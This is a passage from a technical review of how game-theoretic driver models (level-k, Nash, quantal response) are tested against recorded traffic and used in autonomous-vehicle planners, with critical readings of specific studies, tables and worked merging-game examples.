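The chi-squared test and the exact multinomial test both ignore the order of the actions. The chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between recorded and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. It is accurate only with enough data, commonly taken as at least five expected observations per action. That means 35 visits for the uniform model over seven actions, and 500 for a model that gives some action a probability of 1%. The exact multinomial test works with any number of visits. It lists every possible set of counts and adds up the probabilities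 of those that are no more likely than the recorded one. Three identical actions tested against the uniform model give a p-value of 7/343, or 2%.

Instead of passing or failing each state, researchers can score a model by the log-likelihood it gives to the recorded actions of drivers whose data were not used to build it. Suppose a driver slows down on all three visits to a state. With "slow down" third in the list of actions, the K-S test passes both the uniform model and a model that gives this action 90%. But the three actions together have a probability of 73% under the second model and 0.3% under the uniform one, a ratio of 250 to 1. The likelihood also uses states that a driver visited only once, so quick interactions are no longer left out. The uniform model scores 2.81 bits of surprise per action, and a useful model has to score lower. Repeated frames still overstate the evidence,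 so researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole drivers rather than single frames.

When a program picks the level that best fits the data, the p-value must account for that choice. One way is to simulate many data sets from the chosen level's policy, run the same search on each, and count how often the best fit is at least as poor as the real driver's. This takes a lot of computing, though each calculation is simple. One can also examine the p-values from the many separate tests together. Few of them should be small if the model is correct, so thousands of weak tests can combine into a strong one.

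All of the tests so far compare single choices, but small errors in these can build up in a closed-loop simulation, where each action changes the situation the driver faces next. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) trained neural networks on the same government recordings and evaluated them by the likelihood of the real drivers' actions and by how often the simulated cars crashed or left the road in long simulations. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

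A driver model can also pass a comparison with recorded traffic because there is too little data to reveal its errors. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) simulated level-k cars at intersections and compared their average speeds with the INTERACTION recordings, for different numbers of interacting cars. The trends were similar, and the model's 95% confidence intervals lay inside those of the data. This is encouraging, but having fewer recordings widens the data's intervals, which makes it easier for a model to fit inside them. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable error in speed, gap or yielding rate in advance, and require enough data to show that the model's error is smaller.

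## Do game-theoretic models predict real drivers better than simpler ones?

A model can beat random choice even if drivers never think about one another, so it is more useful to compare game-theoretic models with each other and with plain rules on the same recordings. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared 25 models this way at one busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. A drone filmed 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians in midday traffic, which yielded 43,765 decision points. The comparison covers drivers turning left or right, who must deal with oncoming cars, crossing cars and pedestrians.

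### A game in two stages

Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game around each turning vehicle every second. The players are that vehicle, the vehicles in lanes that cross its path, and the cars directly ahead of those. In this hierarchical game, each driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting for oncoming traffic or going ahead with the turn, and then a trajectory that carries it out over the next five seconds. There are nine manoeuvres, each in a normal and an aggressive version, though only some are available at any moment.

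For every combination of manoeuvres, the calculation first finds the trajectories that the drivers would pick and enters the resulting payoffs in a table like the one for the merging game. The drivers then choose their manoeuvres from that table. Sarkar and Czarnecki set the payoff weights by hand, assigning one quarter to distance from other vehicles, one quarter to progress and one half to giving way to pedestrians.

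The models differ mainly in how a driver chooses a manoeuvre:

- *Level-0 only.* An optimistic driver picks the manoeuvre whose best possible outcome is highest. A cautious driver picks the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the merging game, the optimist goes and the cautious driver gives way.
- *Quantal level-k.* Some drivers are level-0, and the rest are level-1 drivers who respond to them with noisy choices. The fitted mixture is about half and half.
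- *Nash equilibrium with errors.* Drivers play their part in an equilibrium but sometimes slip, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones.

Sarkar and Czarnecki combined these with two ways of choosing trajectories, optimistic or cautious, and with three assumptions about which trajectories drivers consider: one typical trajectory per manoeuvre, the typical one plus the extremes of path and speed, or the typical one plus random variations.

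In the Nash model, the probability of a manoeuvre is

P(a) = exp(−λ · loss(a)) / Σ exp(−λ · loss(a′)),

where loss(a) is the payoff a driver gives up by choosing a while the others stick to the equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the model uses the smallest loss. This differs from quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers allow for each other's mistakes.

Under the smallest-loss rule, merging and waiting both have a loss of zero in the merging game, because each belongs to one of the two equilibria. The model therefore gives each action a probability of one half, whatever the value of λ. The rule also makes the Nash models easier to fit than models with a single prediction, because a driver who follows either equilibrium counts as having made no mistake.

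### The Nash models win, for a while

To estimate λ, Sarkar and Czarnecki calculated how much payoff each driver gave up compared with the manoeuvre the model recommends. They assumed that these losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, and let λ vary with the traffic light, the driver's speed, the presence of pedestrians and other circumstances. They then compared the models in three ways:

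- *The size of λ.* A higher value means that drivers were closer to what the model recommends.
- *The Akaike information criterion (AIC)*, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower is better.
- *The log-likelihood of a held-out quarter of the data*, over 30 random splits.

Nash models did best on all three measures. The two with the best AIC scores (−268 and −264) both assume that drivers consider extreme trajectories as well as typical ones, as does the Nash model with the highest λ, about 191. But the Nash model with a single trajectory per manoeuvre predicted held-out choices worse than the other 24 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore recommend a level-0 or level-k model for planners that can compute only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

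The driver's situation affected λ more than the choice of model did. In the model with the best AIC, λ is 17 for drivers preparing to turn left and 760 for drivers in the middle of a right turn. Across all 25 models, λ for drivers preparing to turn left ranges only from 12.5 to 27.7. The difference between situations probably arises because the payoffs describe some moments much better than others, as in the left-turn study by Lian and colleagues, rather than because drivers become 40 times more rational during a turn.

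### Other drivers who follow the rules

Two years later, in the doctoral thesis *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, Sarkar (2022) repeated the comparison on the same intersection with five more models. In these models, a driver assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules and best responds, with some noise. This is a level-1 driver, with level-0 defined as following the traffic rules.

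The new models did best. The best of them has an AIC of −225, compared with −157 for the best mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers, −107 for the best model with only level-0 drivers and −103 for the best Nash model. The Nash models fell from first place to last, or close to it. Sarkar had also revised the payoffs. For example, the safe distance between vehicles now depends on the type of collision that could occur instead of the driver's task. If changes like this can reorder the models, the first ranking reflected one particular payoff function more than it reflected how people drive.

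The size of the new lead is hard to judge. The held-out log-likelihoods in the thesis run into the tens of thousands, so AIC values of a few hundred cannot be plain totals. The likelihood is also based on the size of a driver's loss, not the probability of the recorded manoeuvre. If a model's payoffs were all halved, every loss would halve, the fitted λ would double, and the log-likelihood would rise by 0.69 per decision, although the model would recommend the same manoeuvres. Payoffs in the manoeuvre table do differ between models, because they depend on how the drivers choose trajectories, so some of the differences in fit may come from the scale of the payoffs.

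Counting correct predictions avoids this problem. Sarkar checked how often a model's top choice was the manoeuvre the driver actually chose, and averaged the results over manoeuvres. A table of traffic rules, with no reasoning about anyone, scored 78%. The level-1 model in which the driver expects others to follow the rules came second with 75%. The rules better predicted when drivers wait for oncoming cars and pedestrians, while the game-theoretic models better predicted whether a driver follows the car ahead into the intersection.

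Sarkar's explanation is that many of the recorded situations need no strategic reasoning, such as driving up to the intersection before deciding whether to turn. That seems right, and it led to a second test limited to closely interacting road users at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk. The plain rules did worse there than in the first test, which is some evidence for the game-theoretic models.

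The second test also changed the rewards. Sarkar worked out which weights on safety and progress would make each recorded choice optimal, and trained a simple statistical model to predict those weights from the driver's speed, task and surroundings. The driver models did better with the predicted weights than with equal weights. With equal weights, they did worse than random guessing at the crosswalk, and about the same as random guessing or worse at the intersection. Getting the reward right mattered at least as much as choosing between Nash, Stackelberg and level-k.

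Most of the estimated weights lie near the extremes, so drivers seem to care almost only about safety or almost only about progress. This may be partly an artefact, because when the only options are to wait or to go, a weight near one extreme or the other will usually explain the driver's choice. Sarkar could find weights that explained every recorded choice under every model, so estimating the weights could not have shown any model to be wrong.

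The thesis also helps explain why the models are so hard to tell apart. In many of the games, the same outcome is best for both drivers. If a left-turning driver would rather wait and the oncoming driver would rather go, Nash, Stackelberg and level-k models all predict that outcome. In one version of the payoffs, a driver considers only safety until it reaches an acceptable level, and only progress after that. With those payoffs, almost all the roundabout and crosswalk games had a shared best outcome. The merging game is different because each driver prefers to go first. Ordinary traffic may contain few encounters like that, in which case most recordings can't be used to tell the theories apart.

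### A richer level-0 driver

*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) gives level-0 drivers a rule whose output can change as the encounter unfolds. An accommodating driver waits as long as waiting is safe enough and otherwise goes, while a non-accommodating driver goes as long as going is safe enough and otherwise waits. Each driver has a personal threshold for "safe enough", between −1 and 1. Neither type considers what the other driver wants.

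The games have two players and last six seconds, with a decision every two seconds. A level-1 driver watches the other driver and narrows down that driver's possible thresholds. For example, if an accommodating driver goes when waiting had a safety score of 0.3, that driver's threshold must be above 0.3. The level-1 driver then best responds to what drivers with the remaining thresholds might do. The model therefore has memory, which Köprülü and Yıldız's dynamic driver lacks.

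Sarkar and colleagues compared these drivers with several others:

- *An optimistic level-0 driver*, as in the earlier study.
- *A quantal level-1 driver* who responds to that optimist.
- *Two relaxed equilibrium models.* In one, drivers accept any action that is safe enough for them or at least as safe as the equilibrium action. In the other, they accept other trajectories of the equilibrium manoeuvre.
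- *A robust driver*, designed for autonomous vehicles, who does not assume that the other driver follows any single model.

The test used 1,678 games from the Waterloo intersection and from inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. The score is the match rate, the share of games in which the model allows the driver's recorded behaviour for at least one combination of thresholds. For the quantal models, the recorded behaviour must have a probability of at least 50%.

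| Model | Waterloo, left turns | Waterloo, right turns | inD, left turns | inD, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0, accommodating | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level-0, non-accommodating | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| Level-0, optimistic | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Level-1, responds to the richer level-0 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Quantal level-1, λ = 1 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Quantal level-1, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
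| Equilibrium, any safe enough action | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Equilibrium, same manoeuvre | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% |
| Robust | 56% | 67% | 52% | 53% |

The accommodating level-0 driver has the highest match rate in every column. For left turns in Waterloo, replacing the optimistic level-0 driver with the accommodating one raises the level-1 driver's match rate from 34% at best to 55%. But the accommodating level-0 driver scores 82% without any strategic reasoning, so adding a step of reasoning makes the match worse. Taken at face value, the table suggests that nearly all the fit comes from the level-0 rule.

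The rates for the two richer level-0 rules add up to exactly 100% in every column, which Sarkar and colleagues read as a sign that together the rules capture every recorded decision. This perfect score is much less impressive given that there are only two manoeuvres and the threshold is free, so the pair of rules can describe almost any behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues also seem to have assigned each driver to one rule or the other instead of testing the rules separately. A driver who waits at every step fits the accommodating rule with a very low threshold, and also the non-accommodating rule with a threshold so high that going is never safe enough. Separate tests should therefore produce overlapping rates that add up to more than 100%.

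The rates also do not match the stated number of games. For left turns in inD, 92.089% of 187 games would be 172.2 games. The rate equals 291 out of 316, and the other rates in that column fit the same total, so the study probably counted both drivers in each game and left some games out. If so, the explanation that turning drivers generally give way covers only half of the drivers.

The test is harder for the quantal models than for the rest, because one behaviour has to get at least half of the probability. Their λ values come from an earlier study by other researchers, but a λ chosen for one reward function means little for another. With rewards between −1 and 1, a λ of 0.5 makes choices close to random. If one of two options is better by a full point, the driver still picks the worse one 38% of the time. The best-scoring equilibrium model matches the recordings only if drivers accept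 almost any danger, with average thresholds between −0.84 and −0.94.

Left turns in Waterloo were harder to match than right turns for most of the models that reason about the other driver. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to impatient drivers who creep forward while they wait for a gap. Creeping is neither clearly "wait" nor clearly "go", and no single threshold explains the whole turn. In the German recordings, the left-turning cars are still behind the stop line when the game begins, so their drivers have less reason to creep. Creeping is also a way to put pressure on oncoming traffic, so the models have trouble matching behaviour that game theory should explain.

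### Which manoeuvre, and how

A match rate for "wait" and "go" doesn't measure how the driver waits or goes. Average position error measures the driver's motion but can understate serious mistakes. A model that wrongly predicts a car will drift slightly sideways and hit its neighbour may be off by only a metre.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, propose a procedure that checks the two separately:

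1. Choose recordings of ordinary traffic in which the drivers did not know that anyone was watching, and extract all comparable situations, such as every lane change.
2. Check tactical behaviour, meaning which manoeuvre the model produces. Any crash or departure from the road counts as a failure.
3. Check operational behaviour, meaning how the model carries out the manoeuvre. This covers only the cases that passed the previous step, and the measures come from research on human driving, such as time to collision.

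Siebinga and colleagues tested a driver model from one of the first controllers designed to account for how people respond to an autonomous car. The model maximises a reward with four parts: speed, staying in the lane, staying on the road and distance from other cars. They learned the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from highD, a set of German highway recordings, fitting a separate set to each of 5,581 lane changes to the left. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases, apparently because the weights would have rewarded drivers for deviating from their preferred speed.

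The remaining 3,279 simulated drivers then faced the same situation their weights came from, with perfect knowledge of where every other car would go. The human drivers had all changed lanes safely.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

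If failed fits are also counted as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes. Even the successful reproductions looked unlike human driving. The simulated drivers typically changed lanes about two seconds before they would have hit the car ahead, while people did so about five seconds before. Simulated drivers who stayed in their lane tailgated, whereas people's distance to the car ahead drifts around a comfortable value.

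Many of the collisions result from how the reward weights are fitted. A person who changes lanes in busy traffic passes close to other cars, which the reward penalizes. The fitting procedure can only account for this behavior by making the penalty for being close to other cars very small. With those weights, the simulated driver gains nothing by changing lanes, so it stays in its lane and hits the car ahead because the penalty for colliding is so small. Siebinga and colleagues point out that learning the weights made the flawed reward worse, since hand-picked weights would probably have produced badly timed lane changes rather than crashes.

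This is strong evidence against that particular reward but weaker evidence against reward maximisation in general. The simulated driver planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, which is too short for deciding whether to overtake a lorry. Its acceleration limits came from the largest values in the recordings, so it could speed up at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of a falling object. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge the short horizon and leave longer ones to later work. The test also involved no strategic reasoning, because the other cars' paths were fixed and known.

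### Reward or risk

Overhead recordings show cars' positions, but not when a driver presses a pedal. To measure that, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put nine pairs of people in a simple driving simulator. The two drivers in each pair sat in the same room but could not see or hear each other. On a screen, they saw their cars from above, approaching a point where two roads became one. They could only accelerate or brake, and neither had the right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, and they had to wait 20 seconds after a crash. If neither driver reacted, the cars always collided.

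The experimenters tested 11 combinations of which car was ahead and which was faster, repeating each 10 times per pair of drivers, for 990 trials in all. Position and speed decided most encounters. In five of the ten combinations that gave one driver an advantage, the same side went first in every trial that didn't end in a crash, and in a sixth combination there was one exception. Each extra metre of lead at the merge point roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. Pairs took longest to resolve the conflict when neither driver had an advantage.

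In the merging game, the payoffs don't settle which of the two equilibria will occur. Here the lead and the speed difference were usually enough to determine it, even without a traffic rule. A game-theoretic model could represent this by making the payoffs depend on position. But a regression on those two variables already predicts well, so the game-theoretic model would have to predict the close cases better to be an improvement.

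Drivers in the experiment also picked an acceleration, held it for a while, and then changed it at a few clear moments. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise their expected reward. This counts against models in which drivers adjust smoothly at every instant. It counts less against level-k models like those of the simulated highway and on-ramp, in which drivers choose from a short list of accelerations, although nothing in those models makes a driver keep the same choice for several seconds.

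Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, built an alternative model based on perceived risk and compared it with the same trials. Each simulated driver plans its own speed and predicts a range of positions for the other car from how that car has been moving. Erratic movement widens the range. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. The driver keeps its plan until the risk exceeds a personal upper threshold, then makes a new one. If the risk stays below a lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

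The model reproduces drivers' stepwise use of the pedals and the differences between drivers who react a lot and those who hardly react. It crashed in 29 of 990 simulated trials, and people crashed in 28. It also made some mistakes that people did not. In a few trials, one simulated driver accelerated and then braked to a complete standstill while the other was already braking. The initial speed difference between the cars also had the opposite effect on the strength of the model's reactions from the one it had on people's.

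The thresholds, one pair for each of the 18 drivers, came from the same trials that the model was then compared with, so the agreement shows that the model can describe these drivers but not yet that it can predict others. Siebinga and colleagues also overstate the contrast with game theory. They describe game-theoretic models as assuming rational players who do not communicate, but quantal response and level-k exist to relax the assumption of rationality. The simulated drivers in Siebinga's model also plan by optimising comfort and speed. The difference is that they replan only when the risk becomes uncomfortable, and the drivers with safety thresholds in the Waterloo study do something similar.

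In their 2021 paper, Siebinga and colleagues themselves warned that people in abstract, video-game-like simulators seen from above do not perceive risk as they would on the road. A driver who loses 20 seconds in a simulated crash may behave differently from one who could be injured.

### Learned predictors

The strongest rivals to all of these models are neural networks trained on large sets of recordings. Their simplest form is behaviour cloning, which adjusts a policy π to copy what people did, by minimising

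(1/N) · Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), summed over the N recorded situations,

where ℓ measures the difference between the policy's action and the recorded action. The designer specifies no reward and no theory of what drivers believe about each other. In their 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues report that such methods are now in wide use in traffic simulation and increasingly in vehicles on the road. Popular simulation platforms such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still mostly rely on simple rules or replay recorded paths.

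Results for game-theoretic models and learned simulators are rarely comparable. Researchers test learned simulators on shared benchmarks such as the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The two Waterloo papers compare game-theoretic models with each other and with simple rules. Two of their main measures, the loss in payoff and the match rate over safety thresholds, don't apply to a network without payoffs or thresholds.

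Sarkar makes one comparison with learned predictors. The difference in length between the recorded trajectories and the closest trajectories in the game is about as large as the errors of leading learned predictors. But Sarkar picks the closest trajectory after looking at the recording, and compares lengths rather than positions over time. The result shows that the game's options cover real driving well, not that the model chooses the right one.

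The simulator by Pham and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because it predicted the same recordings about as well as their diffusion model without game theory. But it also relies on a neural network to predict how the scene develops, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of strategic reasoning. On this evidence, adding game theory to a learned simulator has not measurably changed its accuracy.

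## How does a planner use a model of how other drivers reason?

A level-k model could be useful to a planner even if it predicts recorded traffic no better than other driver models. The planner needs a separate forecast of the other driver for each action the ego vehicle might take, and a level-k policy can supply these forecasts. The model also reduces the other driver's intent to one unknown, the level, which the ego vehicle can estimate from that driver's behavior over the next second or two.

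### Estimating the level while driving

A planner of this kind repeats four steps several times a second:

1. Keep a belief, meaning a probability for each level the other driver might be at.
2. Observe the other driver's latest action and update the belief by Bayes' rule, so that levels that made the action likely gain probability.
3. Search the sequences of actions open to the ego vehicle over the next few seconds for the one with the highest expected reward under that belief.
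4. Carry out the first action of that sequence, discard the rest and start again.

Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, because the end of the plan keeps moving forward with the car.

In the merging game, suppose a level-1 driver on the main road yields 90% of the time and a level-2 driver 10% of the time. The ego vehicle starts with a belief of 50% for each, so the chance of a yield is 50%, far below the 85% that makes merging worthwhile. Then the other driver slows down a little. If each level slows with the same probability as it yields, Bayes' rule gives

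P(level-1 | slowed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the chance of a yield rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That is still not enough to merge, but a second slowing is.

| Observed so far | Belief in level-1 | Chance of a yield | Merging is worth | Waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | −4 | 0.5 |
| One slowing | 90% | 82% | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| Two slowings | 98.8% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
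| Two slowings, then holding speed | 90% | 82% | −0.16 | 0.18 |

Observing the other driver can never raise the estimated chance of a yield above 90%, because even a driver known to be level-1 fails to yield 10% of the time. With a crash payoff of −C, merging is better only if that chance exceeds (C + 1)/(C + 3), which reaches 90% at C = 17. If C is larger, the ego vehicle waits no matter how often it has seen the other driver slow down. Real crashes are much worse than C = 17 implies, so the decisions of a planner like this would depend heavily on how much noise the modeller gave the level-1 driver.

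The second slowing may also be less informative than it looks. If the driver braked once and the planner sampled the result twice, the chance of a yield is still 82% and the ego vehicle merges too early. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun's method for estimating levels from recordings also counts one decision several times, but there it only distorts an estimate.

### Roundabouts and intersections

*Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds this loop for an ego vehicle that meets one other car at a roundabout. Its level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary obstacles, and so drives as if they will stay out of its way. As in the merging game, level-1 drivers then give way, and level-2 drivers push ahead much as level-0 drivers do. The planner therefore considers only level-1 drivers, who are cautious, and level-2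 drivers, who are aggressive. Which levels are cautious or aggressive depends on the level-0 rule, and in the highway simulator level-0 was the most cautious.

The planner departs from the textbook loop in three ways, and each of them matters.

It does not use Bayes' rule. At moments when the two types would act differently, it checks which type the other car's action matched and then sets

P(aggressive) ← 0.4 × P(aggressive) + 0.6 × (1 if the action matched the aggressive type, 0 if not).

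The probability is at least 0.6 after an aggressive action and at most 0.4 after a cautious one, whatever came before. The planner's decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below 0.5, so it is determined by the last action that could tell the types apart. By contrast, a Bayesian planner that had seen the driver slow down twice would still assign 90% probability to level-1 after one contrary action.

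The roundabout planner also treats the likelier driver type as certain. In the merging game, a planner that did this would merge after seeing the other driver slow down once, because a level-1 driver yields 90% of the time, which makes merging worth 0.8. A planner that used the full belief, which leaves a 10% chance that the driver is level-2, would wait. The roundabout planner goes further and assumes that a cautious driver always gives way, because its simulated drivers choose without noise.

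The planner predicts what a cautious or an aggressive driver would do from the present positions, then holds those actions fixed while it searches for the ego vehicle's best sequence. A candidate plan that edges forward therefore meets the same predicted response as one that hangs back. Within each plan, this is still the predict-then-plan approach, though with a better forecast. The other driver's reactions enter only when the planner replans a moment later. A level-k policy could predict how the other driver would respond if the ego vehicle edged forward, but this planner doesn't use the policy that way.

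Searching all these sequences during a drive would take too long, so Tian and colleagues solve many random situations in advance and train three neural networks to reproduce the answers. One network detects moments when the types differ, one identifies which type an action matches, and one chooses the ego vehicle's action. A decision takes 34 milliseconds on a laptop. The third network chose the same action as the full search in 97.4% of validation cases.

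In 1,000 simulated encounters with cars that followed one of the two types, the ego vehicle succeeded 93.4% of the time. Failures include collisions, leaving the road, crossing into oncoming traffic, and deadlocks in which neither car moves. Tian and colleagues then had seven people drive the other car with a keyboard, ten times each, and the ego vehicle succeeded in 62 of 70 trials (88.6%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 94%. The study also did not test a simpler controller for comparison, so it does not show what estimating the driver's type adds.

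The loop worked well in one of the human trials. The operator accelerated to enter first, so the planner classed them as aggressive and slowed down. When the operator saw that the cars were too close and braked, the planner reclassified the operator as cautious and went ahead. The planner's short memory helped because the operator had changed their mind, but the planner would have made the same switch if the operator had only tapped the brake lightly.

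*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* extends the planner to several cars and to four-way and T-shaped intersections, with a separate belief about each car. The cars travel at up to 5 m/s, and every quarter of a second the planner looks four steps (one second) ahead. With six possible actions per step, each car has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences. To find a car's level-2 plan, the program must first find the level-1 plans of all the others, which in turn depend on level-0 plans. A neural network again learns these plans in advance.

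In the roundabout study, the network learned only from situations chosen beforehand, so small errors could build up once the car reached a situation missing from the training data. In one simulation, a car driven by a network trained this way didn't turn sharply enough to get around the central island. The newer version uses an algorithm named DAgger, which lets the partly trained network drive, records the situations it gets into, and adds them to the training data with the correct actions. With this training, the car made the turn.

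The updating rule also changed. It now raises the probability of the level that matched the driver's action and rescales all of them, so from 50% the belief goes to 62%, 69% and 74% after one, two and three matching actions. After three, a single contrary action no longer changes the planner's choice. This longer memory also makes recognition slower. In one failure, the ego vehicle and a level-1 car at a roundabout kept yielding to each other for so long that the episode counted as a deadlock. The suggested remedy is a larger updating step, which would bring back some of the old jumpiness.

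Cars of the same fixed level sometimes deadlock or collide at these intersections, as the merging game predicts. The planner that estimates levels does about as well at each intersection as a fixed-level car does when the other cars are of the level it handles best. However, the other cars in these tests follow the same level-1 and level-2 policies that the planner uses to predict them. The planner therefore only has to pick the correct one of two models, whereas both models could be wrong for real drivers.

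### What the planner assumes the human knows

A level-k driver sees where the other cars are but does not know the ego vehicle's plan. Other game-theoretic planners make stronger assumptions about what human drivers know of that plan, and these assumptions largely determine how assertively the ego vehicle drives.

In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues proposed a planner in which the ego vehicle leads a Stackelberg game whose moves are whole trajectories. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that this makes the human a pure follower, who must see or exactly predict the ego vehicle's future path, treats it as fixed, and never tries to influence it. This assumption is reasonable over a fraction of a second, but hardly over several seconds. As the leader in the merging game, such a planner merges at once, without needing a belief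 about the other driver.

In the alternative from Fisac and colleagues, the human sees only the ego vehicle's current action. The planner's upper layer plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step, the human sees the ego vehicle's action and responds by the logit rule of quantal response. The upper layer works backwards from the last step, computing the future reward each driver can expect from every situation. The lower layer plans detailed steering and acceleration for only the next half second. It adds the upper layer's value for the situation at the end of that half second to its own objective, so the planner can favor short plans that turn out well later.

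In the merging game, this planner's choice depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, the other driver yields to a merge 75% of the time, so merging has an expected payoff of −1 and the ego vehicle waits. It merges when λ is above roughly 0.18. Fisac and colleagues found a similar switch in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, where the ego vehicle overtook at λ = 1 and stayed behind when λ was below 0.3.

With both layers, the planner merged or overtook in all three simulated highway scenarios. With the lower layer alone, the ego vehicle merged slowly when it started ahead of the human and failed to get in front when it started behind. The lower layer still failed to overtake when its horizon was extended to two seconds and its search started from several different manoeuvres, which suggests that the gain did not come just from looking further ahead. When the simulated human kept a constant slow speed, this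 extended version drove up behind and then braked abruptly, because it kept predicting that the human would speed up and make room. Adding the 2016 planner's calculation of how the human's best response changes with the ego vehicle's plan led to a collision in the harder merge.

This is fairly good evidence that assuming too much foresight makes a car dangerous, but it comes from a handful of simulated encounters with one simulated driver. The measure of success also favours assertive driving, because a manoeuvre counts as successful if the ego vehicle ends up in front. The vehicle's reward includes a preference for being ahead as well. In the overtaking scenario, one version reached 144 km/h, about 18 km/h above its target speed. Another first drove up close behind the human to press them into changing lanes.

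A planner can also soften the leader-follower assumption by treating the human's role as uncertain. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a planner that estimates the probability that the human is the leader or the follower, much as the roundabout planner does for types, and lets the role change during the encounter. It plans five seconds ahead at an intersection and requires the chance of breaking the safety rule to stay below 2%. This limit replaces a crash penalty and is strict enough that, in the merging game, the ego vehicle would never merge if a level-1 driver yielded only 90% of the time.

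### Plans that branch

The planners so far commit to one sequence of actions and revise it later. Contingency planning keeps several futures open: the plan has a shared beginning and then splits, with one branch for each way the other driver might turn out to behave. Formally, the planner chooses the shared part u₀ and the branches uₖ together to maximise

R(u₀) + Σ P(k) · Rₖ(u₀, uₖ), summed over the possibilities k,

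where P(k) is the current belief. With a level-k model, the possibilities are the levels.

For example, in the merging game, suppose the ego vehicle can watch the main-road driver for two more steps before it commits. If it had to commit now, its best choice would be to wait, which is worth 0.5. Watching for one step gains nothing, because the ego vehicle would wait whether or not the driver slowed. But the driver slows twice with probability 0.41, and merging is then worth 0.57 more than waiting. Watching for two steps and merging only if the driver slows both times is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.57, or about 0.73. The ego vehicle should accept a loss of speed or comfort worth up to 0.23 to keep the merge possible, for example by staying level with the gap.

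A planner that only replans would also detect the second slowing if it were still beside the gap. But it chooses its first step without accounting for what it may learn later, so it rates waiting as the better option and may brake. If it does, the gap is gone by the time the driver slows again.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces how researchers have combined contingency plans with game theory. Earlier branching planners treated other cars as following fixed predictions, while game-based ones let the other drivers respond. In 2024, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues built the branches into the game. Newer planners treat the other drivers' intentions as the hidden information in a Bayesian game. These methods usually assume that the other drivers are rational optimisers, an assumption that a level-k model would relax. In 2026, Chen, Mou and colleagues used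 level-k predictions in a contingency planner for intersections without signals.

Branching takes a lot of computation when there are many cars. If each of n cars can be at one of two levels, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three cars need 8 branches and ten need 1,024. In practice a planner would have to drop unlikely combinations or consider only the nearest cars. The table compares the four approaches.

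| Planner | What the human knows, by assumption | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k with a belief | Present positions and speeds, plus a guess about the ego vehicle's level | Training networks in advance; 34 milliseconds per decision on the road |
| Leader-follower | The ego vehicle's whole planned path | Solving the human's problem again for every candidate path |
| Hierarchical | The ego vehicle's current action, and its path for the next half second | Solving a game in advance on a grid of positions and speeds |
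| Contingency with level-k predictions | The same as for level-k | One branch for every combination of levels |

The hierarchical planner's grid has 73,831 situations if the human stays in one lane and 226,800 if the human may change lanes. It is this small only because Fisac and colleagues compress the eight quantities that describe two cars into three or four. Each additional car multiplies the size of the grid, so the method handles one human driver at a time. Every type of road also needs its own grid. The level-k planners scale better because they hold the other cars' plans fixed.

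### Levels inside a neural network

Neural networks that learn to drive from recordings can also use levels. Huang, Liu and Lv introduced this approach in 2023 with GameFormer, a network that predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and all nearby road users in rounds. In each round, the network revises every road user's predicted path based on the previous round's predictions for the others. The rounds take the place of levels, and the designer doesn't need a reward function or a hand-written level-0 rule.

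*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies level-k reasoning to a world action model, a network that predicts how the road scene will develop and uses that prediction to choose the ego vehicle's actions. It gives an existing system, DriveLaW, two action networks, one for the ego vehicle and one shared by up to ten other road users. At level k, each network receives the predicted scene and a compact summary of everyone else's level-(k−1) actions, then produces the next four seconds of movement.

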